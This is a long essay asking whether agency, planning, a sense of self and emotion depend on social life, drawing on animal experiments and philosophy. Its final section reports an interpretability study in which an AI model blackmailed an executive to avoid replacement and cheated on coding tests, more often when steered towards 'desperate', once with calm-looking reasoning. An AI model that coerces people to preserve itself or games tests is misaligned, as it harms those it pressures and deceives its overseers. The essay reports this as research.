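Brain size is a rough guide to an animal's abilities, and it can miss much of what controls behaviour. Basava and colleagues measured the central nervous system, including the lobes that process vision, but not the nerves in the arms. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, reports that the arms contain three fifths of an octopus's 500 million neurons. Even a severed arm grips what its suckers touch and pulls away from a pinprick. Group life may also reduce the work each brain has to do, because a worker in an insect colony that divides labour may need to handle only a few tasks.

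Tests of behaviour provide more direct evidence about agency, since they can measure abilities that help an animal pursue a goal. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes a study that tested self-control in 36 species. In one task, animals learned to find food in one place, watched it being moved to another, and then had to resist searching in the old place. Species with larger brains did better, but group size made no difference.

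Living in groups may mainly improve animals' social skills. Szabo and Ringler cite a study of six lemur species in which group size predicted how well the animals took account of another's perspective, but not their self-control. Other skills seem to depend on how a species feeds. Crows and jays that store food do better than related birds that don't store food on tasks that involve remembering places, but not on tasks that involve remembering colours.

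Storing food also gives birds a reason to watch each other. Western scrub-jays move their hidden food if another jay might have seen where it was, but Bastos and Taylor report that they do this only if they have stolen from other birds. Experience as a thief apparently teaches a jay to expect theft. The jay is therefore a good example of an animal that learns to model its peers by dealing with them, but it learns this to keep food it was already storing.

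Comparisons like these cannot show where agency came from, because every species in them already looks for food and avoids danger. Researchers would need to compare agents with non-agents. Since even a bacterium counts as an agent here, that comparison would have to reach back to the first cells or earlier. Bacteria compete for sugar, but they can find it without information about their competitors.

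The origin claim also has a problem with timing. An organism can gain from modelling other agents only if there are agents to model, so some kind of agency must have come first. Very simple agents could plausibly have become more capable by modelling one another, and Tomasello's later stages describe something like this, but that would explain only how agency developed after it had begun.

### Lizards raised alone

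The origin claim could still be true of individual animals if each one has to deal with others before it can have goals. Researchers can test this by raising animals alone.

Szabo and Ringler did so with tokay geckos, lizards that live in pairs or families and care for their young. They removed seven geckos from their parents immediately after hatching and left 13 others with their families. After six months, they moved the family-raised geckos into separate enclosures, and a month later they began testing all 20.

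The geckos had to take a cricket held next to an unfamiliar object, leave a box to enter an unfamiliar tank, and learn to touch a card to get a cricket. The two groups were about equally wary of new objects, explored the tank about as much, and ate about as many crickets. On average, they also learned the card task about equally well, although a few of the family-raised geckos did much better than all the others.

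The geckos raised alone were slightly quicker to enter the tank, but the evidence for this difference was weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.25 (1 would favour neither a difference nor its absence). The study was too small to rule out modest effects. The families had larger enclosures, which could have affected the results, and none of the tests involved another gecko.

Earlier experiments on skinks, another family of lizards, had mixed results. Tree skinks raised alone learned as well as those raised with an unrelated skink of the same age, and were about as likely to use what they learned by watching another skink. But White's skinks raised with their mother made fewer mistakes over time when escaping a simulated predator, while those raised alone did not improve. Szabo and Ringler suggest that growing up with adults may matter more than growing up with other young.

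These experiments suggest that company can affect how well some lizards learn. They provide no evidence that a lizard needs company to have goals, since geckos that had never lived with another gecko still hunted crickets and learned a new way to get them. These geckos are the nearest real equivalent of the castaway, but the comparison is imperfect because people looked after them, the crickets they hunted were also animals, and they inherited their brains from ancestors that lived in families.

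Many octopuses grow up in similar isolation in the wild. Their parents provide little or no care and often die after breeding once. Other members of their species can be dangerous. Researchers have seen at least occasional cannibalism in 21 of the 79 cephalopod species that Basava and colleagues studied. Yet the common octopus can find its way around, solve problems and use tools.

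## Whether planning and a sense of self are learned from others

Even if agency in general doesn't come from interacting with others, two human abilities might. People plan months or years ahead, and they have a *self-model*, information about their own habits, wants and abilities that lets them predict what they will do. A man who puts his alarm clock across the room because he knows he would otherwise switch it off and go back to sleep is using his self-model to plan.

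The narrower claim, about origins, is that people learn planning and a sense of self from other people. If so, the castaway who has lived alone since she was a baby could mend her fish traps, but she couldn't store food for next year's storms or know that she is a heavy sleeper.

### Seeing oneself through others

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead gave a classic version of this claim in the early twentieth century. He held that people become aware of themselves by taking the attitude of others towards them. A child who plays shop alone is first the shopkeeper and then the customer, so she practises responding to herself as someone else would. In an organised game such as baseball, she has to keep in mind what all the other players expect of her. Eventually she internalises the expectations of a whole group, which Mead called the *generalised other*, and judges her own behaviour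 by them.

Edwardes (2019), in *The Origins of Self*, gives gossip the role that Mead gave to play. The argument has four steps:

1. Early humans kept track of who liked or disliked whom in their group, but had no need to include themselves in the picture.
2. They began to share this information, telling one another things like "Alf likes Beth".
3. Sooner or later, someone told Alf something about Alf. To add it to what he knew about the group, he had to think of himself as one more member.
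4. As more people told him about himself, he combined their opinions into a conscious self-model.

A vervet monkey called Kitui may show what an animal misses without the third step. Edwardes recounts how this low-ranking male three times gave the alarm call for a leopard when there was only a strange male trying to join the group. The call kept the stranger in a separate tree. But Kitui apparently did not consider how he looked to the others, and didn't climb a tree himself. This gave him away, and the other monkeys began to ignore his false calls.

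The third step has a gap, however. If someone tells Alf that Alf is greedy, he learns something about himself only if he already knows that he is Alf. He needs some way to distinguish himself from other people before he can learn about himself from their opinions.

Our ancestors may have first noticed that they caused things when they acted together. When two people lift a log, each has to learn how much of the movement comes from her own effort. But a castaway has the same problem when she pushes a log just as a wave lifts it, and she can solve it by pushing at some times and not at others. A partner's effect is harder to separate from her own than a wave's, since he tends to push when she does. The skill may therefore have started in people acting alone and become more useful when they acted together.

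### Reading one's own mind

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that we know our own beliefs, desires and other attitudes only by interpreting ourselves, quickly and unconsciously, with the same faculty we use to understand other people's minds. Carruthers allows that we have direct access to what we perceive and imagine. For example, a woman who notices that she keeps picturing the sea and looking up train times might conclude that she wants to go to the coast, much as her husband would if he could also see what she was imagining.

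Part of his evidence is that people sometimes sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour. In *Why should any body have a self?*, Hohwy and Michael retell the case of a woman with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres. Researchers gave her right hemisphere an instruction to leave the room. When they asked her left hemisphere what she was doing, she said she was going to get a soda, and then she did get one. An onlooker who had not seen the instruction might have made the same guess.

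This suggests that people can interpret themselves without noticing. It doesn't show that they always do, since they might usually look inward and guess only when they find nothing there.

Even if Carruthers is right, people need not learn about themselves from others. The faculty could develop without teaching, and the castaway could apply it to their own mind.

### Growing into a model of other people

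Hohwy and Michael explain how someone could form a self-model without interacting with others. On their account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its *prediction error*, the difference between the predicted and actual input. If a light keeps vanishing, someone may be waving a hand in front of it, or you may be blinking. To predict the light well, the brain has to represent your body as one of the causes of what you see. It also has to represent less obvious causes, such as your moods and character. If you keep leaving parties early, you may be growing introverted or depressed, or the parties may have got worse.

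Acting helps to decide between such explanations. Suppose the castaway's fire goes out most nights. Either the wood is damp or she sleeps too heavily to tend it, and she starts out thinking these equally likely. She dries some wood and tries again. If she is a heavy sleeper, the fire still has an 80% chance of going out, but if damp wood was the cause, the chance is only 20%. It goes out, so the probability that she is a heavy sleeper rises to

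(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

She has learned something about her own character from a fire.

Hohwy and Michael see a problem with this process. A self-model affects the behaviour that it describes, so it may seem free to drift away from the facts. They argue that dealing with other people keeps it accurate, through a loop that begins in infancy:

1. Babies learn to treat the adults around them as agents who have goals and choose ways to reach them.
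2. They use this understanding to copy adults. At around 14 months, they copy the parts of an action that matter to its goal and ignore the rest. At about 18 months, if they see an adult try and fail to close a drawer, they tend to copy what the adult meant to do.
3. By copying adults in this way, they become more like the agents they took the adults to be.
4. Other people can then predict them more easily with the same kind of model, and so can they themselves.

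Adults' expectations reinforce the loop. For example, adults are more likely to interpret a baby's crying as anger if the baby is a boy, and children come to conform to these expectations.

The loop could explain why a child who grows up in Lisbon becomes predictable to people in Lisbon, including herself. But it presupposes an ability to model agents, and the need for a self-model comes from acting on the world, so the loop explains neither the ability nor the need. It may not be essential for making a self-model accurate either. If the castaway wrongly decides that she is a light sleeper and counts on waking to tend her fire, it will keep going out until she corrects her belief.

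### What conversation demands

Pettit (2025) argues in *When minds converse* that human minds are special because humans can speak, and not the other way round. On this account, six distinctive abilities first emerge as social skills in conversation, and people then internalise them. O'Madagain (2026), reviewing the book in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, lists the six as judgement, reasoning, questioning whether things are as they look, holding values, holding one another to those values, and treating one another as persons.

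The argument for judgement involves two people who want to catch deer together. One says the deer are in the valley and the other says they are on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they settle this, so each has to give evidence. Since such disagreements will recur, both do better if they get used to checking their evidence before they speak.

Pettit's approach avoids an old objection to theories that trace thought to language: nobody can learn a word for something they cannot yet think about. In his account, disagreement only gives people a reason to develop the ability to check, so the new thoughts don't have to come from words.

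In lectures on the same theme, Pettit (2019) claimed that speaking ensures that creatures with minds have these abilities, and asked separately whether speech is necessary for them. Even if conversation always produced careful judgement, a creature that never talked might still acquire it in another way.

O'Madagain and colleagues tested this with three- and five-year-olds looking for a marble. When three-year-olds saw two contradictory clues to its location, one after the other, they went with the later one. When they saw one clue and then watched another child choose a different place, they were more likely to look for further evidence. Great apes, by contrast, looked again after seeing contradictory clues but largely ignored a partner's choice.

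O'Madagain points out that an animal hunting alone also benefits from double-checking when signs conflict, because it will catch more prey than one that runs after each sign in turn. So there may be more than one way to acquire the habit of checking.

The children's results fit the order of events Pettit describes, but they show only what prompts three-year-olds to check. The children may already have been able to check, and may have found another child's choice harder to ignore than their memory of an earlier clue.

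### Ordering a cake a week ahead

Cognitive scientists mainly model human planning as a search through a decision tree, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026). In these models, a planner imagines each action she could take, then what she could do after each one, and so on, and chooses the branch that leads to the best result. With three options at each step, there are 81 possible sequences of four steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Nobody could plan a whole month this way, so people must use shortcuts.

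The Substack writer eliasschmied argues that people get their long-range plans from one another, and that planning is mostly a collection of social habits. Suppose a woman thinks of princess cake and orders one for next week. On the usual account, her brain has built a model of the world from experience, and the model predicts that ordering will lead to cake. She wants that outcome, so she places the order. On the social account, she vividly imagines only eating the cake. She learned the habit of ordering food in advance from people around her, along with the story that if you order a cake, it comes.

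The main argument for this view is that the rewards of planning often come too late for the brain to learn easily from them. The woman gets her cake a week after the phone call, and she has done thousands of other things in the meantime, so her brain would have trouble working out from the reward alone which action brought the cake. But if people admire those who think ahead, their approval can reward a child at once for talking and acting like someone who does. People also copy the habits of those who succeed, so over generations the habits that survive tend to be useful ones, even if nobody who follows them has worked out why they help.

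In a discussion with eliasschmied, one reader objected that a person locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would surely get better at it. eliasschmied agreed, but said that people can learn alone only when results come quickly. Another reader suggested that reasoning could spread from short plans to longer ones, because a method that works gets used more. The castaway might find that reeds bend better after an hour's soaking, learn to start the slow part of a job first, and later apply that lesson to work that takes a season. eliasschmied answered that the reader needed to define this general reasoning ability more precisely.

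A third reader described planning a move to Britain. He worked out which visa suited him, when he would need it, and so when he had to ask to graduate. He estimated his chances from other applicants' reports, and wrote his application for officials who he thought would mark it against a fixed list of criteria. eliasschmied replied that such a person had probably absorbed these ways of thinking because he wanted to be diligent or clever, and that his reasons for remembering that visas exist were also social. That could explain why he had the pieces of the plan, but not how he fitted them together in a situation new to him, unless he learned that from others too, for instance from teachers who told him to work step by step.

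A system can acquire planning habits by imitation, as language models do when they learn from text that contains many human plans. Further training then strengthens the patterns that work. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, instead used a search method that its programmers built in. Because both approaches work in machines, these examples don't show which one human brains use.

eliasschmied says that broad ideas of this kind are usually not strictly falsifiable. But if long delays defeat anyone who learns alone, animals should not be able to prepare for the future unless others teach them or evolution has given them a fixed routine.

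### Animals that plan without lessons

Storing food does not by itself show that an animal plans. The Austrian biologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels alone, without nuts or soil. When he gave them nuts, they made the movements of burying them on a hard floor. Nobody had taught them to do this, but they may not have been thinking about winter.

Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues found more flexible behaviour in western scrub-jays. They alternated the birds between two rooms each morning, and gave them breakfast in only one. Then one evening they let the jays store pine nuts in either room for the first time. The jays stored more in the room where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment, the jays got a different breakfast in each room, and they tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked.

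Critics have suggested that jays may simply like to spread each type of food around. But if the birds were planning, they did so without being shown how to use these rooms or ever being rewarded for storing food there.

Other animals can choose a route or use a tool without lessons. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed *Portia* jumping spiders where they could see prey and two walkways, only one of which led to it. The spiders usually took the right one, even when they had to turn away and lose sight of the prey. Ben Kenward and colleagues hand-raised four New Caledonian crows and showed two of them how to get food out of holes with sticks. The other two started doing it without being shown.

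In these experiments, the benefit came within a day at most, so people's ability to plan years ahead could still depend on others. Each skill may also have evolved for a single purpose. A jay that stores food for the next morning may be unable to prepare for anything else, whereas people plan for things as different as weddings, wars and moving to another country.

### Children's games and office assistants

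The mathematician David Mumford thinks AI systems will need to learn much of what children learn by playing together. In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), he writes that at about four or five, children begin to play cooperatively, remember past events, look forward to future ones and understand that other people have minds. They still can't make complex plans, such as those that combine smaller plans or include alternatives in case something goes wrong. Adult planning skills develop fully only in adolescence.

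Mumford proposes that an AI office assistant should start as an apprentice, learning about its co-workers' jobs and personalities and remembering its own mistakes. One language model could serve many such agents, each with its own sense of its role among its co-workers. He calls this a "Shesha architecture", after a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. Finding data to train the agents may be the hardest part. Mumford suggests that novels can serve as simulations of social life, but is unsure whether reading them would help.

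As an example of what can go wrong, he describes an Anthropic experiment in which an AI model ran an office vending machine. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and the model ordered a whole supply and lost money. Someone who knew the office might have recognised the joke, but the model could also have avoided most of the loss by buying one cube and waiting to see whether anyone else wanted one.

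Mumford makes a plausible case that an agent must understand its co-workers to perform well among them, but his evidence is weaker on where planning comes from. Children learn to cooperate years before they can make complex plans, so cooperative play is evidently not enough to teach complex planning. Both abilities may also depend on the brain maturing. Mumford notes that myelin, the insulation nerve fibres need to work properly, forms rapidly in the first five years and again in adolescence.

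### A self that maintains itself

A different account of the self starts with survival. On this view, any agent that has to cope with a changing and often hostile world must maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, as a bacterium does. Thinking uses time and energy, but thinking too little can cause serious harm, as when a navigator wrecks a ship. An agent needs a self because something has to bear both the loss of time and energy and the harm from mistakes, and weigh one against the other.

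The account also explains how a self could arise from many competing parts. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because bargaining over each task separately is expensive. Cells may form bodies for a similar reason, since a cell surrounded by copies of itself has more predictable surroundings than a lone cell. The body then has to control its parts, as immune cells do when they kill cancer cells. If AI systems come to need similar control over their parts to keep learning, they might develop selves without anyone's help, although this is speculation.

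A liver cell is not a peer of the person whose liver it belongs to, and she learns nothing about her character from how it interacts with other cells. This answers a possible objection from supporters of the social view, that the other agents are still there but inside the agent.

The two accounts mostly explain different things. A bacterium can maintain itself without a self-model, and Alf can learn from gossip that people find him greedy, but gossip doesn't regulate his body. Self-maintenance could help fill the gap in the argument from gossip, because Alf's body responds differently to his own hunger and injuries than to other people's long before anybody mentions him.

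### Learned from others or tried out on them first

A child might predict her mother's behaviour before her own because her mother taught her how to make such predictions. Or she might have developed the ability without being taught and used it on her mother first because her mother interested her most. Both explanations allow the same order, so we can't decide between them by observing which skill appears first.

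The abilities to recognise other people's beliefs and one's own often seem to appear together. In one common test, a researcher shows a child a sweet packet that turns out to contain pencils. Three-year-olds tend to say that another child will expect pencils, and that they themselves expected pencils before they looked. Children generally start to answer both questions correctly at about the same age. This would happen if they used a single faculty for both, but also if they knew their own beliefs by looking inward and had only just grasped what a belief is. Carruthers likewise holds that studies of child development do not settle how people know their own attitudes.

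Training experiments would be more informative. Researchers could have some three-year-olds practise finding marbles alone with clues that sometimes conflict, and others practise with a partner who sometimes disagrees. If both groups started to double-check when later tested alone, disagreement would be only one way to acquire the habit. If only the second group did, that would be good evidence that children learn it through other people.

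Differences between families could provide similar evidence about planning. If children learn planning as a set of habits, those from homes where nobody prepares far ahead should find it hard to plan even for something they badly want. If other people only give children their first occasions to plan, children from different homes should differ in what they plan for but much less in how well they plan. Researchers would have to allow for income, since a family that can't count on next month's money has less reason to plan ahead.

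Raising a child in isolation would be unethical, but researchers could test whether a machine can learn to plan alone. They could train it by trial and error in a simulated world with no other agents and no human text, where some actions are rewarded only after thousands of steps. If it learned to prepare for situations it had never met, that would show that long delays don't make learning alone impossible. Children might still learn to plan from their families, because copying a plan that works is much quicker than discovering one.

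## Whether emotion requires a social life

According to premise 5, emotion, like cooperation, comes from the need to model and communicate with others. But a child doesn't need to be taught to fear a large dog running at her, although she may learn from her family how to plan for next winter. People use the word "emotion" for at least four things, and the premise is more plausible for some of them than for others. Suppose the castaway is mending a fish trap in shallow water when a shark swims towards her.

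- Her *emotional state* makes her drop the trap, speeds up her heart and sends her ashore.
- Its *expression* is what an onlooker could notice, such as her wide eyes and her scream.
- The *concept* of fear is what she would need in order to recognise that she is afraid, or that a seal fleeing the same shark is.
- The *feeling* is what being afraid is like for her.

A person can have the concept of fear without having the state itself. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, 2026) describes a patient, S.M., who has lost the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. She handled snakes and spiders without showing fear, did not learn to fear a warning signal, and apparently did not feel afraid either. Yet she had no trouble describing what frightens people and what they do about it.

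There is no agreed way to tell whether an animal or a machine has feelings, so researchers who compare species mostly study emotional states instead. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* compares this to talking about a laptop's memory, by which we mean that the laptop stores and retrieves information, whether or not it experiences anything.

### An interrupt for a busy system

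In 1967 Herbert Simon, an American economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, gave a reason a system might need something like emotion even if it lived alone. He considered a system that has several goals but can attend to only one at a time. The castaway might need an hour to mend a trap. If she never looks up, a fire could reach her hut, but if she keeps looking up, she may never finish. She needs something that monitors her surroundings in the background and interrupts her work when another goal becomes urgent. On Simon's account, emotion does this job. The interruption is useful even when the threat is a fire, so the argument doesn't depend on other agents.

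Adolphs places emotional states between reflexes and deliberate action. A reflex such as the knee jerk is fast but always produces the same movement, while deliberation is flexible but far too slow for dealing with a charging tiger. An emotional state such as fear is a central state that many kinds of input can produce, including a tiger, a bear or a person with a gun. It then coordinates many kinds of response, such as hiding, running or fighting.

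In 2014 David Anderson and Adolphs proposed features that researchers could look for in any animal without knowing what it feels. Four of these *emotion primitives* are:

- *Valence*: the state is positive or negative, and moves the animal towards something or away from it.
- *Scalability*: it varies in strength, as anxiety can grow into panic.
- *Persistence*: it outlasts whatever set it off.
- *Generalisation*: different events can set it off, and it affects how the animal responds to other things.

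*Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of seven features, including social communication. If an animal needed all seven to have emotions, premise 5 would be partly true by definition. But an animal that never met another of its kind could have the other six: the four above, automatic onset, and effects on the whole body.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued, largely from experiments with electrical stimulation of animals' brains, that mammals inherit seven basic emotional systems, more than Simon's argument needs: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic and play. "Panic" here means the distress of a young animal separated from its mother. The first three systems could serve an animal that lived alone, but the other four mostly concern other members of the same species and would presumably not have evolved without them. That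 supports premise 5 for some emotions. However, because the systems are inherited on Panksepp's account, an animal does not have to acquire them from its companions.

### Flies, cuttlefish and octopuses

Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, looked for emotion primitives in an animal with a very small brain. They put single male flies into circular arenas one centimetre across, filmed them for ten minutes, and measured how far they walked and how close they stayed to the wall. Anxious rodents keep to the edge of an open space, so the researchers used wall-following as a rough measure of valence. They used distance walked as a rough measure of arousal.

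In one experiment, flies that had spent a day alone on a vibrating shaker without food walked further and kept closer to the wall. Both measures returned to normal after a day with food, rest and the company of other flies, including females. In another experiment, tapping the arena on a table five times increased wall-following, and a second round increased it further. The effect of a single round wore off within half an hour. Hunger, heat and electric shocks also made flies keep to the wall. Diazepam, a drug for human anxiety, reduced wall-following, as did activating neurons that signal reward.

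These results fit all four primitives, although the evidence for generalisation is weak. A fly in such a small arena can do little except walk near the wall or away from it, so different treatments were likely to produce similar behaviour. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that they did not measure any bodily sign of arousal, such as heart rate.

In the fly study, flies kept alone with food for two days walked more and stayed closer to the wall, and they partly recovered once they were back among other flies. Isolation can therefore bring on the state, which counts against the idea that it needs company. But these flies had lived in groups beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how a fly that had never met another would behave.

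Cuttlefish come closer to living a solitary life. In *The effect of unexpected rewards on decision making in cuttlefish*, Chung, Darmaillacq and colleagues (2022) housed each animal in its own container from a month after hatching and tested it at two months. They offered nine cuttlefish a choice between two live shrimps in clear boxes. One shrimp was half as long as the other, three quarters as long, or the same length. Before some randomly chosen trials, the cuttlefish got an unexpected tiny shrimp. They then made the two harder choices faster, and still preferred the larger shrimp when there was one.

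This resembles the way a pleasant surprise can make a person more optimistic, but eating or hunting may just have made the cuttlefish keener to hunt. Two further experiments, with six cuttlefish each, suggest this simpler explanation. When the extra shrimp came before every trial, and so was no longer a surprise, the animals chose faster in all three tests. When they struck at a shrimp behind a plastic sheet and failed to catch it, they chose faster in the two harder tests. Only the surprised animals got faster without becoming less accurate, but the groups were small and the later ones came from a different batch. Chung and colleagues doubt that their method is suitable for testing emotion.

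Adolphs gives octopuses as an example of emotional behaviour that varies with the danger. An octopus that anticipates a threat may camouflage itself, as a mouse may freeze. Faced with the threat, it inflates itself, and if the danger is severe and close, it squirts ink and jets away. This looks like one state that produces different responses as it grows stronger, but it could also be three separate reflexes with different triggers. Adolphs doesn't report a test that would distinguish the two. Researchers could frighten an octopus and see whether it stayed wary of unrelated things. If it did, that would be strong evidence against premise 5, because most octopuses grow up without parents or companions.

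### Why bumblebees don't settle it

The best-known experiment on insect emotion used bumblebees. As Baciadonna and colleagues describe it, Solvi and colleagues trained bees to expect sugar water at one colour on one side of an arena and plain water at another colour on the other side. They then showed the bees colours and positions in between. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of concentrated sugar approached these ambiguous targets faster than bees that had not. A drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, removed the effect.

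Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, argue that the sugar may only have made the bees more eager to forage. The rewarded bees had warmer bodies, a sign of greater eagerness, and the 61-centimetre arena was probably too short to reveal small differences in flying speed. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, reply that motivation is itself a mental state, and cite later work that still favoured an emotion-like explanation.

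Whoever is right about the bees, the result can't settle whether emotion requires a social life. Bumblebees grow up in colonies, so finding emotions in them would be consistent with either answer. Most bee species are solitary, and running the same experiment on one of them would be much more informative.

A single behaviour is also weak evidence of emotion in any species. Many animals stop trying to escape something unpleasant after repeatedly failing, a condition called *learned helplessness*. It resembles despair, but Chittka and colleagues report that researchers have produced it in decapitated cockroaches.

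### From by-product to signal

Emotional expression is more closely connected with other agents than emotional states are. Fear changes an animal's breathing and muscle tension, which in mammals and birds alters the sound of its calls. At first such a change is a cue, like the injured deer's limp. If other animals respond to it in a way that benefits the caller, selection can exaggerate it until it becomes a signal. Baciadonna and colleagues propose that social life turned by-products of internal states into emotional signals in this way. On their account, simple forms of arousal and valence came much earlier, since even some single-celled organisms have them.

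A honeybee forager that meets a hornet near a flower patch flees, returns to the hive and gives a vibrating "stop" signal, which discourages other bees from recruiting foragers to the patch. Baciadonna and colleagues report that dopamine levels fell even in nestmates that had not met the hornet, and that feeding the bees dopamine reversed the effects. The signal apparently passes on part of the forager's state as well as information about the hornet.

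Faces may have changed in a similar way. Adolphs notes that the brain region that controls the facial muscles is proportionately larger in apes and humans than in monkeys, probably because apes and humans communicate more with their faces. This history is hard to test because nobody can observe the ancestors in which the changes happened.

Even an animal without companions can have emotional expressions that evolved because of their effect on others, since the receiver of a signal may be an enemy. When an octopus inflates itself, the display, unlike jetting away, works only if a predator sees it and is put off.

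### Monkeys raised without company

Animals raised alone can still show fear, which suggests that emotional states don't require company. In the 1950s and 1960s, the American psychologist Harry Harlow separated baby rhesus monkeys from their mothers soon after birth. He gave some of them two dummy mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. These monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, even when the wire one held the milk, and they ran to the cloth one when a strange toy frightened them.

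Harlow and colleagues kept other baby monkeys in total isolation for three, six or twelve months. Those isolated for three months largely recovered. After six months or more, the monkeys crouched, rocked and clutched themselves when they met others, and hardly played. Isolated females that later had young often neglected or attacked them. But isolation harmed the monkeys' performance in learning tests much less than their social behaviour. Some that had spent six months alone improved greatly after living with younger monkeys, which clung to them and tried to play.

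Monkeys raised alone still showed fear, and if anything too much of it. In 1966, the psychologist Gene Sackett found that monkeys can develop some fear of other monkeys without meeting any. He raised monkeys alone for nine months and showed them slides. When they were about 80 to 120 days old, pictures of threatening monkeys began to disturb them, though they had never seen a real monkey threaten or attack. At that age, they also rarely touched a lever that would bring up those pictures.

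For rhesus monkeys, then, company seems necessary for calming down, playing and responding suitably to others, but not for being afraid. Some of the damage may not be due to the lack of company, because total isolation also left the monkeys with very little to see or do. A lack of company also need not cause the same damage in other species. Growing up alone did not make the tokay geckos noticeably warier of new objects, for example. A young rhesus monkey normally spends its first months clinging to its mother, so isolation removes something its development relies on.

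### Concepts, guilt and pride

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives other people a much larger role. According to her theory of *constructed emotion*, the body supplies fairly general sensations, such as a racing heart and unpleasant tension. The brain turns them into fear, anger or excitement by applying concepts that people learn from their culture. One person waiting to go on stage might experience a racing heart as dread, while another experiences it as excitement. On this view, the castaway could feel agitated and bad when the shark appeared, but without a shared concept of fear, she would not experience fear as we know it.

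Brain imaging provides some support for Barrett's theory. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites an analysis of hundreds of imaging studies, which found that categories such as fear and anger did not match consistent activity in distinct brain regions. Adolphs replies that Barrett's theory explains emotion concepts, not emotional states. People in these studies often have to think about what they feel to report it, which involves their emotion concepts. The states depend on older structures beneath the cortex, and S.M.'s case suggests that concepts can survive damage to those structures.

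If Adolphs is right, the castaway could certainly have the state of fear. She might also form a rough concept of it by noticing that sharks, fires and high cliffs all make her heart pound and her legs move. But she would have nobody to share that concept with, so it could not be a cultural one.

Guilt and pride give premise 5 its best support. People feel guilty about having wronged someone, and guilt moves them to make amends. If the castaway tore a trap through carelessness, she might be annoyed and mend it, but she would have nobody to apologise to. She could perhaps feel guilty about injuring a turtle, if she understood that it could suffer. Guilt would then require her to think about another creature, but not to have been brought up by anyone. Whether she could feel pride depends on what the word covers. She could be pleased with a well-made drying rack. If pride must include some thought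 of other people's admiration, her pleasure is not pride, although it may encourage her to build another rack, as pride would.

### Emotion learned from text

Language models acquire emotion concepts from people without growing up among them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how these concepts affect Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character had that emotion. The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and calculated

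*v*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − *m*

where *m*(*e*) is the average activity for stories about emotion *e*, and *m* is the average across all the emotions. After removing patterns that were also prominent in neutral text, they had an *emotion vector* for each word.

These vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user said they had taken a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous, even though nothing else in the message changed.

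To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it works. They first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and gave each one a chess-style rating based on how often it won. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. Under the usual chess formula, an activity that had won half the time against another would then win about 77% of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

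Another experiment used an invented office scenario. The model, acting as an email assistant, learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it towards "desperate", at 5% of the typical size of the model's activity, raised this to 72%, and the same amount of steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

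Steering also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks it could not complete honestly, from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A state can therefore change a language model's behaviour without being visibly expressed, as fear can in a person who hides it.

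Adolphs remarks that S.M. had the concept of fear, which is just what a language model would have. But her concept did not stop her from touching the snakes, whereas Claude's concept of desperation changes what Claude does. The vectors resemble emotional states in that respect. They also have valence, they vary in strength, and many situations activate them.

Persistence is more doubtful. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for lasting activity representing the feelings of the Assistant, the character Claude plays, and did not find it. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, they can track a character's emotions instead of the Assistant's. The model can look back at earlier text, so it may be able to recover an emotion when needed without maintaining it. Steering, however, kept a vector active throughout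 the blackmail test, so it may exaggerate what the vector does in normal use. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active in versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, but the correlation was imperfect.

Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors are better described as concepts than as emotions. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for a while. They see no such changes in Claude, whose network performs the same fixed sequence of steps for each word. But a fixed sequence doesn't rule out such changes, because how much weight a model gives to each earlier word depends on its current activity. Researchers could measure whether steering towards "afraid" makes it give more weight to threats.

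Claude is probably the clearest case of emotion-like states that came from modelling others. In its first stage of training, the model learned to predict text written by people, and representing anger makes it easier to predict what an angry customer will write. Later training taught it to play the Assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the result to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The model's emotion vectors work in much the same way for the Assistant as for two speakers called Person 1 and Person 2. Small models can have them too. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering changes the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

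These states have a social source, but Claude had no childhood, companions or family. The closest thing it had to an upbringing was its later training, which adjusted emotional patterns it had already learned from text. This training made the "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors more active and the "playful" and "enthusiastic" ones less active.

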